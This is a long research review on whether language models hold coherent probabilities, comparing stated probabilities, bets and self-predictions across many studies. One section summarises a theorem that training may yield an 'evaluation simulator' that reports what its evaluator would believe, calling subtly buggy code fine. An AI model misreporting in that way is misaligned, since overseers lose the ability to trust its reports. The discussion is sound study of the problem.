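GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, made almost no errors on complements. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave it questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had made 78 judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. GPT-5 answered the questions once for each person, with instructions to respond as someone of the same age, sex, education and home state, and to give its first impressions.

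The probabilities that Biden and Trump would win a given state should sum to one. People's sums were off by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. For the four possible combinations of winners in a pair of states, people's sums were off by 1.25 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.001. GPT-5 strongly favoured Trump in Missouri and Montana and favoured Biden in Michigan, so it did not get these results by answering 50% to everything.

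GPT-5 did less well on "and" and "or". In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events on its own. People did so in 58.5% of theirs. "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" implies "Biden wins Ohio", so these errors are failures to accept a consequence of a single claim. In 18.7% of cases, GPT-5 gave "A or B" a lower probability than A. These percentages include violations of any size, and most of GPT-5's were small.

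The design of the experiment may explain much of the contrast. GPT-5 had its seven most recent answers in context. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave a probability for Trump winning Ohio, its answer for Biden was still in context and it could subtract. By the time it reached combinations of states, its answers about single states had usually dropped out. The questions about combinations were grouped by pair of states, so related answers may have been in context there too. The near-perfect sums are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 would give complementary answers in separate conversations.

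### Implications with one premise

Li and colleagues also tested single-premise implications, without letting either system see its earlier answers. If the label is entailment, it is not neutral, so "the label is not neutral" must be at least as probable as "the label is entailment". Every question stated that only one label applies, so a coherent bettor satisfies K here at every threshold. Jev rated the implied statement more than 0.05 less probable than the premise in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen3.8-27B's first-token readout did so in 14.5%.

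These rates are low partly because an inequality is easy to satisfy. For example, the first-token readout gives average probabilities of 0.11 for "entailment" and 0.42 for "not entailment", which should sum to 1. If it gave 0.40 to each of the other two labels, both would still be less probable than "not entailment", so neither implication would be violated.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, used a stricter rule. They compared a claim with a narrower version and a broader one, and required the broader claim to be strictly more probable. A model that gave 0.99 to both would fail, although these answers are coherent. Some of the failures they counted could therefore be due to rounding.

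A model could score perfectly on comparisons between two claims and still contradict itself across a larger set, as with the seven horses. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own tests, which check whether the probabilities for pairs of related claims are compatible but not whether a single probability distribution fits everything the model believes.

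### Easier questions with less confidence

Questions with several steps are a harder test of closure. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, uses a set of tests called CoherenceBench. In these tests, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was more confident about a two-step question than about its second step 31% of the time, even though the easier second-step question supplied the correct answer to the first step.

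That rate is for agreement among repeated answers. The rate was 4.9% with stated probabilities, nearly all of which were close to 1. On smaller samples, Matta and colleagues found rates between 14% and 40% for five other models. The standard errors were 7 to 9 percentage points, too large to rank the models reliably.

Some of these apparent violations may be coherent. Suppose a model is asked which river flows through the capital of Australia, and it wrongly assigns a high probability to the capital being Sydney. It might answer "the Parramatta" with a confidence of 0.9. If it is given the correct capital, the question becomes which river flows through Canberra, and it might answer "the Molonglo" with a confidence of only 0.5. CoherenceBench would count this as a violation because the easier question received less confidence. But a single probability distribution can produce both numbers,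 because the model gives Sydney a high probability of being the capital and is more confident about Sydney's rivers than Canberra's.

Matta and colleagues rely on an entailment between the correct answers in the dataset. But a model's confidence depends on what it believes the first answer is, so the requirement holds only if the model would have given the supplied answer itself. The 31% therefore includes both failures of closure and ordinary mistakes about the first step. A cleaner test would keep only the questions whose first step the model reliably gets right.

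### Answers that change with the context

All of these tests compare answers from different prompts, and an answer may change with the prompt even when the question stays the same. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026) tests for this by preceding each question with a sentence on the same topic that has no bearing on the answer. For example, a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019 might follow the remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their careers. The paper compares 30 answers with such additions to 30 without, and its "cross-contextual consistency" score measures how little the distribution of answers changes.

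Stable answers were more often right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a correct answer had an 82% chance of getting a higher stability score than an incorrect one, averaged over 16 models. The chance was 79% when the score was agreement among repeated answers to the original prompt, and 49%, no better than chance, when it was the models' stated confidence. On a set of arithmetic problems, the figures were 92%, 86% and 53%.

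The measure is introduced through logical entailment, but it tests whether a prompt reliably leads to the same response, so it is only indirectly about closure. A model that gave 0.97, 0.98 and 0.60 to the three claims about the Danube in every context would be perfectly stable but would never accept the conclusion.

Instability does, however, cause failures of closure, because closure requires two answers to the same question to agree. Dragonevskiy compared first-token probabilities for the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the guaranteed profit from buying a ticket at the lower price and selling it at the higher one was 0.064 per ticket, so the two probabilities differed by about 0.13 on average. They differed by more than 0.5 for 13% of the claims.

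Coherence depended on the subject. The same model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on questions about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the median profit from negations and rewordings was above 0.4. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model being unsure of these facts. Jev's errors on negation also occurred mostly where it was unsure. A test that uses only well-known facts, such as the course of the Danube, may therefore make a model look more consistent than it is on questions where someone needs a probability.

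### Conclusions from the model's own answers

The mistake about Canberra would not matter if the test took the model's own answers as premises. Some early systems used such answers to make a model's output more consistent. BeliefBank (Kassner and colleagues, 2021) added a memory for the model's beliefs. ConCoRD (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Dragonevskiy classes both as methods that enforce consistency when the model answers rather than during training. Their consistent output is useful, but it does not show that the model would accept the consequences without help.

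Tests that use a model's earlier answers to derive a constraint on a further answer are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. The 2024 test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* has this form, but it recorded only whether a model accepted each claim, so Adams's bound cannot be applied to its results.

Dragonevskiy collected first-token probabilities for p, "if p then q" and q from four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The median profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the models ranged from $0.345 to $0.500 per ticket. Most of this profit must come from something other than a failure of closure, because even a model that violated Adams's bound as badly as possible, by giving 1 to both premises and 0 to the conclusion, would lose only a third of a dollar per ticket.

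An opponent can make larger profits only when the model gives the conditional too low a probability. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true. Suppose a model gives 0 to both "the Danube flows through Paris" and "if the Danube flows through Paris, Paris is in Hungary". An opponent can buy tickets on both for nothing, and one of them is sure to pay, for a profit of 0.50 per ticket. Yet many people would also reject such a conditional, because they use "if" to state a connection between the two claims. Dragonevskiy treated this test as exploratory for that reason. Claims linked by their content, like the three about the Danube, avoid the problem because they don't require the tester to ask about a conditional.

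Potash's test with hidden causes also uses premises that the model supplies, and the best recent models gave answers within two percentage points of the probability those premises implied.

Filbry and colleagues tested longer sequences with the game of twenty questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They also obtained the model's probability of a "yes" to each question for each animal under consideration. Suppose a model initially considers an otter and a dog equally likely, and gives "Does it swim?" a 0.9 probability of a "yes" for the otter and 0.3 for the dog. After a "yes", Bayes' rule requires a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 for the otter. The test checks only whether the model's later probabilities follow from its earlier ones, so it doesn't matter whether 0.3 is a sensible figure for dogs.

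Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested departed substantially from the required probabilities after a few questions. By the end of the game, a player that updated by Bayes' rule gave the correct animal a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than the models did. The models' own answers therefore already contained much of the information needed to do better, but the models failed to combine it.

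Three of the models could also reason before answering, and all three were much more consistent when they did. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent with its own answers for up to ten questions. The earlier questions and replies remained in its context, so this did not test consistency across separate conversations.

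## Whether stated probabilities match a model's bets

Andrews and Sarkar computed Dutch books by having an imaginary bettor trade at the model's stated probabilities, so the model never chose a bet. Other researchers have asked models to choose bets and compared their choices with the probabilities they stated when asked directly.

### What a bet adds

Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim loses nothing by saying "90%", but would expect to lose money by betting at those odds. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) summarises Leonard Savage's theory, which is built on choices of this kind. If an agent's preferences among its options satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with a unique set of credences. An observer could then infer those credences from the agent's choices, without asking for a number.

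A language model's bet is only text, like its stated probability, so it is no better as evidence of what the model believes. It is still useful as a second answer to compare with the stated probability, because the two should agree if they come from the same belief.

Inferring a credence from a bet requires knowing what the bettor values. Suppose someone with $100 and a credence of 0.6 in rain refuses to stake $50 on rain at even odds. The bet has an expected profit of $10, so an observer who assumes the person cares only about average profit will conclude that their credence is below 0.5. But if the person values money logarithmically, so that halving it is as bad as doubling it is good, refusing is correct because a 40% chance of falling to $50 outweighs a 60% chance of rising to $150. Experimenters who study people can at least assume that they prefer more money to less, but Yamin, Tang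 and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that assuming a specific utility function is hard to justify for a language model.

A model also gains or loses nothing from a bet described in a prompt, and it may simply write what a gambler would do. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, used an invented currency called LLMCoin and acknowledges doing very little to convince the models that it mattered. The prompts for the two halves of the experiment also differed in more than the bets, since one addressed the model as "a careful forecaster" and the other as "an expert gambler and forecaster".

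Offering a model a bet also changes the prompt by adding information about the odds. A market price of 0.25 is evidence that an event is unlikely, and even a remark about a phone battery at 70% affected GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. A related problem with people is that stating a probability can influence what they do next. Researchers can prevent this with a model by asking for the probability and the bet in separate conversations, but then only one conversation includes the odds. Bets about the model's own probabilities test introspection instead.

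### Scoring rules and incentives

A single bet shows only whether a credence is above or below a price. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score can reveal the exact number. Someone who reports r for a claim pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. With a credence of p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r = p. A penalty of 1 − r or r, without the squares, would not work. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would then expect to pay 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. The Brier score amounts to a large bundle of bets. Imagine one-dollar tickets on the claim for sale at every price from 0 to 1, where reporting r means buying all the tickets that cost less than r. The average profit is largest when r = p, since the buyer then takes every ticket worth more than its price and no others.

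This reasoning assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise the average penalty, so we again face the problem of not knowing its utility. Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed by about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more. The stronger models may already have been giving the numbers that a proper scoring rule rewards, or mentioning a score may not have worked as an incentive.

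Rewards during training are a real incentive because they change how the model behaves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what such rewards can guarantee. In its setting, an evaluator rewards answers that it judges correct. An agent is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator will consider most probable.

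Suppose a software engineer rewards a model for correctly reporting whether code contains errors. If the engineer's verdicts are always right during training, a capable honest agent and a capable evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, on code with an error too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent reports the error, while the simulator reports that the code is fine, as the engineer would. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among agents that perform equally well in training may therefore produce the simulator. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator.

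Bets have the same weakness because someone has to settle them. If a model predicts that the engineer will miss an error, it should bet that the code is fine, whatever probability it assigns to the error existing. Its bet would reflect its prediction of the engineer's verdict. A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this, because the score depends on the same verdict.

The theorem shows only that rewarding behaviour cannot rule out a simulator, not that training will produce one. It does not rule out methods that favour honest agents in some other way, such as by examining a model's internal activity. It matters less for questions whose answers the evaluator will eventually see, such as tomorrow's stock return.

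### Bets against a prediction market

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of stated probabilities with bets. It uses 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

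Pal and colleagues first measured each model's belief in two ways, by asking for a probability and by reading the first-token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet up to $100. In one version, the model was to maximise its expected money, which means staking everything on the side with the better odds. In the other, it was to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. The best stake on "yes" is then a fraction

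(p − m)/(1 − m)

of the total, where p is the model's credence and m is the market price. This is the Kelly criterion. With a credence of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, the best stake is $18.30.

A model could fail this test just by being bad at betting, so Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75 for heads. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of four cases, and the other six models never did. GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake exactly right, even though one of the two worked examples in the prompt was wrong. That example gave $13.30 as the Kelly bet on "no" for someone with a credence of 0.15 in "yes" at a price of 0.25, when the formula gives $40.

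On the Metaculus questions, the models often bet on the wrong side given their stated beliefs. No model chose the side its belief favoured more than 79% of the time, with either way of measuring belief and either goal. Strong models, including the GPT-4o pair, chose the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' stakes were also further from the best stakes than a stake of zero would have been.

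The stakes are weaker evidence than the choice of side. At a price of 0.454, the bet that maximises expected money is $100 on "yes" if the model's credence is 0.46 and $100 on "no" if it is 0.45, so a change of 0.01 in credence can produce the largest possible error. The prompt also required a bet, so a model whose credence had moved to the market price still had to choose a side, even though neither had a higher expected return.

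Random variation between conversations could also explain some of the bets on the wrong side. Suppose a model's estimate is above the market price in 80% of conversations and below it in the rest. Two separate conversations will then agree on the better side to bet on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This figure can't fall below 50%, however much the estimates vary, so something else must be pushing the GPT models' bets away from their stated beliefs. The market price is an unlikely cause, because an estimate that moves part of the way towards the price stays on the same side of it. The worked example may be a better explanation, since the Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print has only one, a bet on "yes". If a model copied that side while its stated probabilities were mostly below the market's, it would usually bet against its own stated probabilities.

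Each model's choices of side under the two goals were correlated at around 85–90%. So the models had fairly stable preferences about which side to take, but their stated probabilities did not reveal those preferences.

The same models did better when their answers were challenged. Pal and colleagues asked factual, scientific, mathematical and programming questions, told the model that its answer was wrong, and recorded whether it stuck to the answer. A consistent model should stick more often to answers it is more confident in, so they scored each model by the rank correlation between its confidence and its rate of sticking, from −1 to +1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, the two highest scores, although both usually bet against their stated beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

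### Medical decisions without an assumed utility function

Yamin and colleagues tested only what any reasonable utility function would require, so they did not need to know the model's own utility function. They described patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, the model decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two of the four tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used statistical models, built by a paediatric expert, of fever and crying in children.

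One requirement is that the stated probability include all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. A model may state a 30% probability of heart disease for many patients but diagnose it in only some of them, because its choices are partly random. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

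The other requirement is that the model's decisions follow its stated probability. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues search for any set of values for the actions that would make the model's choices move in this direction, rather than specifying the values in advance. They count a failure only if no such set exists.

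Both requirements are needed. A model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would meet the first, because its decisions would contain no information. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both exactly when a nearly rational agent, whose choices may be partly random, could hold the stated beliefs and behave the same way. Even then, the model may not hold those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still meet both requirements.

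Every model failed the first requirement on every task, though the stronger models failed by only a small amount. When Yamin and colleagues predicted illness from the stated probability, adding the model's decision reduced the squared error by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second requirement mostly held. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly violated the requirement in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

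These failures could arise even if the model's actions match its beliefs. If the model reaches slightly different estimates in two conversations, its decision in one adds information about the patient beyond the probability stated in the other, simply because it reflects a second estimate. Rounding has a similar effect, since a model that says 30% for every patient it considers between 26% and 34% likely to be ill may still treat those patients differently.

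### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for this kind of noise by treating every answer, including a stated probability, as an imperfect sign of an underlying belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model assessed 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result.

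For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. It gave a numerical probability in one, a rough judgement of the probability in two, and a decision in 13. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, offered a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one otherwise, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. A model that only maximizes its average result should act in all three when the probability is above one third.

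Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number between 0 and 1 that would account for a model's answers about each case. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second number for each case did not improve the predictions.

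Stated probabilities measured this number well. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models gave less informative probabilities, and their decisions depended on the prompt's wording. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be reasonable given risk aversion. The strongest models showed little of this difference and acted at close to the probabilities the prompts specified.

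A model that judged patients by age alone could also do well here, because all of its answers would depend on one number. Its belief would be crude, but its stated probabilities would still explain its decisions. In a harder test, the method predicted the best models' decisions in a kind of prompt and a subject area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. This required a number that not only put cases in order but also meant roughly the same thing as a probability from one subject to another.

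### The size of a stake

Todasco studied the size of models' bets rather than which side they took. Three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They either only made predictions or also started with a million LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, but the stakes were more informative than this difference, which could be chance in a pilot with nine runs per condition.

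| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 and above | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may arise because the models had more coins to stake in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. They bet in four rounds of 150 predictions, saw the results after each of the first three, and could not stake more in a round than they owned. In the first round, they could stake at most 6,667 coins per prediction on average. By the fourth, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, enough for about 28,700 per prediction. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds, close to the table's figures for small and large stakes. A model that staked a fixed share of its balance on every prediction, regardless of confidence, would have shown some of the same trend.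 This cannot explain why the predictions with the largest stakes were right more often than the average prediction in any round.

Todasco did not ask for probabilities, so his results cannot show whether stakes match stated beliefs. They do suggest that stakes can be a useful sign of confidence when the odds are even. With other odds, a sensible stake depends on the gap between credence and price. By the Kelly criterion, someone should stake 12.5% of their money on an outcome they consider 30% likely if the market probability is 20%, but only 10% on one they consider 82% likely if the market probability is 80%.

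In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents bet on matches at a bookmaker's odds. Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence that its pick would win, but only 0.13 with its estimated advantage over the market. Claude's stakes had a correlation of −0.20 with its confidence, because it staked more on outcomes it rated as unlikely but underpriced. Those bets tended to lose, and Claude was the only agent to lose money overall. But staking more on an unlikely outcome can be consistent with a bettor's beliefs, and the losses show only that Claude's beliefs were inaccurate.

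Stakes can also reflect habits that have little to do with belief. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes simulated slot-machine games in which a LLaMA model that could choose its stakes tended to bet a growing share of its balance as the game went on. If stakes measured confidence, this would mean the model was becoming surer of winning.

### Why the studies disagree

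Pal and colleagues conclude that models often act against their beliefs, while Smolin and Wilder conclude that beliefs explain what capable models do. Some of this difference comes from which models were tested. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Smolin and Wilder found that consistency improved with capability across their nine models, the best of which came from the GPT-5.6 family. Yamin and colleagues' results fit this trend, since GPT-5 did better than Llama 4 Scout. Pal and colleagues also found that better forecasters tended to bet more in line with their beliefs, but with only seven models, this correlation could easily be chance.

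The studies also apply different standards. Pal and colleagues require a bet to be on the correct side of an exact price. In Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, a model can act at the wrong probability and still do well if it does so consistently. For example, a model told to act at a 20% probability might always wait for 40%. It would be consistent, but it would bet on the wrong side whenever its credence was between the two. The strongest models acted at close to the right probabilities, so the difference matters mainly for weaker ones.

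The match between beliefs and bets also depends on how many answers are collected. Pal and colleagues compared a belief from one conversation with a bet from another. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning. A model that reasons separately in two conversations may therefore reach different beliefs, each of which fits what it does next in that conversation. This could lower the match considerably, though not to below half.

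The tasks also differ. A patient's record contains most of the evidence a model needs, whereas a model's estimate of a company's revenue in 2027 can vary more from one attempt to the next. A market price may also be close to the model's own estimate, so that a small difference determines which side is correct. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus questions several times each, with worked examples on both sides, would help to separate these explanations. So far, the evidence that capable models act on their stated probabilities comes mainly from cases where the prompt supplies the relevant facts.

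### Whether the numbers are credences

Even if a model's bets matched its stated probabilities perfectly, one could still doubt that it has credences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, because many of them want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which makes sense only if models have some. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual measurements would detect them.

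One of Keeling and Street's reasons is that a model picks its words partly at random, so it could have stated a different probability. Agreement among repeated answers has a different problem, because it depends on the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, but they see no established reason why the spread of answers should then match the model's credence.

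Smolin and Wilder's results address part of this. They used a temperature of 1, and a single stated probability predicted the best models' decisions well despite the randomness. But Keeling and Street have in mind credences as real mental states that cause behaviour, which they contrast with the view common in economics that credences just summarise consistent choices. Results like Smolin and Wilder's are the right kind of evidence for credences in the economists' sense, and are now fairly strong for capable models. They show that one number summarises a model's answers, but not that the model contains a mental state that causes them.

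In a blog post, Wilder takes a position closer to the economists'. He thinks attributing beliefs to a system is worthwhile if it helps predict what the system will do. But because sufficiently strange beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour, he also requires the beliefs to be ones a reasonable agent would have, given its information. This seems the more useful standard for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's stated probability, who needs to know what the model will do with it.

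*Are language models rational?* argues that whether coherence requirements apply to a model depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, while imagining something false is not a mistake. Training on text alone rewards a model for predicting how text continues, even when the text is mistaken. The paper argues that such a model's internal states are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world, so coherence requirements don't apply to it and it can't be irrational. Further training can change this if it rewards true answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for.

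The betting studies do not test this distinction, because their models had already been through such further training. It is also unclear how the argument applies to a model whose training rewarded both true answers and pleasing ones. The argument's proposed measure of credence uses only next-token probabilities, so on this account bets are not needed to find out what a model believes. The choice of measure matters because a model could look irrational on one and nearly rational on another. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for a claim and its negation, for example, were much less coherent than its stated ones.

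In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents its beliefs. Accuracy requires the representation to be right about most things the model is in a position to know. Coherence requires it to follow the rules of logic and probability, and uniformity requires it to work the same way across subjects. The fourth standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when producing answers and decisions. These standards are a better guide than a single test because a model can meet some and fail others, and can meet each one to a degree.

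Yamin and colleagues, like Potash, compared a model's direct answer, in this case the probability of an illness, with the value implied by its other answers. The gap was usually much larger than for a simple statistical model. Models that matched decisions to beliefs well did not necessarily have small gaps, so an agent can act on its probabilities even when they contradict each other.

Yamin and colleagues describe their work as a way of testing use, and Smolin and Wilder's predictions across subjects bear on uniformity, but both studies look only at what models write. To show that a model relies on an internal representation, researchers must change it and check whether the model's bets change too. Pal and colleagues did something similar for a model's tendency to stick to its answers. They found a pattern in the internal activity that separated sticking to an answer from giving way to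 a user, and strengthened it while the model answered. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised their Mistral model's consistency score from −0.47 to 0.46. But that pattern might have little to do with the probability the model assigned to its answer.

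## Whether a model knows its own probabilities

Axioms 4 and 5 concern an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. They are easy to test on a language model because anyone can ask it the same question again in a new conversation. A bookmaker can therefore offer the model a bet on its own probabilities, such as "asked afresh, you would give p a probability above 0.6", and check whether the claim is true. The model can set odds on this claim as it would on any other.

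Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.7 in 97 of every 100 fresh sessions and 0.5 in the other three. In a separate session, it gives 0.5 to the claim that its probability for p would be above 0.6. An opponent pays the model 50 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if that claim is true, then asks the model about p. The ticket pays 97% of the time, so the opponent makes 47 cents on average. If belief requires a probability above 0.6, the model believes p but does not believe that it believes p, which violates axiom 4. The test of axiom 5 uses a claim to which the model nearly always gives 0.4. If the model again gives 0.5 to "above 0.6", the opponent sells it the ticket for 50 cents and almost never has to pay.

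Neither trade is a Dutch book, because the opponent sometimes loses. The model's probabilities may still be coherent, but it is wrong about itself.

If the model can reason before it sets a price, it can work out that its probability for p is 0.7 and price the ticket accordingly. This is fine if the goal is only accurate self-reports, but researchers looking for more direct self-knowledge usually forbid such reasoning. Claims near the threshold are hard with or without it, because a model whose answers vary between 0.55 and 0.65 cannot predict which side of 0.6 the next one will fall on. The introspection theorem for logical inductors also makes an exception for such cases.

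The claim must also be about a specific readout. A model might state a probability of 0.7 for "yes", have a first-token probability of 0.95 for "yes", and answer "yes" in all of 16 sessions. The claim "above 0.8" would then be false for the stated probability but true for the first-token probability and the answer frequency. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gives a reason to expect such gaps. When a prompt asked models to give an answer with a certain probability, the frequency of that answer jumped like a step function instead of rising in proportion to the requested probability. Reasoning also complicates the first-token readout. In the framework of *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), each piece of reasoning leads to its own distribution over the answers, so the claim has to be about either the next run or the average over many runs.

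### Reports compared with string probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) measured the probability that a model assigns to a whole string of text. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference was the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences. For its reported preference, they asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

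The models usually preferred the grammatical sentence on both measures. But on the 294 pairs where the models differed from one another, the correlation between a model's direct and reported preferences was never above 0.25.

A weak correlation could still reflect some self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's reports matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. A model could pass this check just because it resembles itself more than it resembles other models. They therefore included near twins, OLMo 2 models trained from different random starting points. A model's reports predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. After adjusting for how similar each pair of models was, they found that reports matched a model's own probabilities slightly worse than similarity alone would predict.

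The result was the same in a second experiment, where models chose which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts came from Wikipedia or recent news, and others were nonsense sentences or random strings of words with no right answer. The result was also the same for the largest models alone.

This is strong evidence that the models did not use their string probabilities to answer such questions. It is weaker evidence about axiom 4, because the questions were about English, not the model. A person asked which of two sentences is better English judges the sentences rather than predicting which one they would be more likely to say. String probability also depends on how common the words are, which a good judge of grammar should ignore.

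### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own behaviour. A typical question showed the model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and asked what the second character of its output would be. The model had to answer without reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

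They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

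Binder and colleagues' calibration test is the closest to axiom 4. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a probability of 0.7 that the second character of its answer is "a". The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, with no probabilities, but Llama's average error on such probabilities still fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points on a task about animals. Training a different model on the same behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

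The ability was narrow. Models could not beat the simple guess when asked about a longer output, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no special advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes its answer to the imagined prompt and then extracts the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures on long outputs, since a model can't compute a whole film review before writing its first word.

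The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a small Llama model was asked for a question it would probably get wrong. It proposed "What is the capital of France?" and later answered it correctly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. A model may therefore need training in self-prediction before it can use whatever self-knowledge it has.

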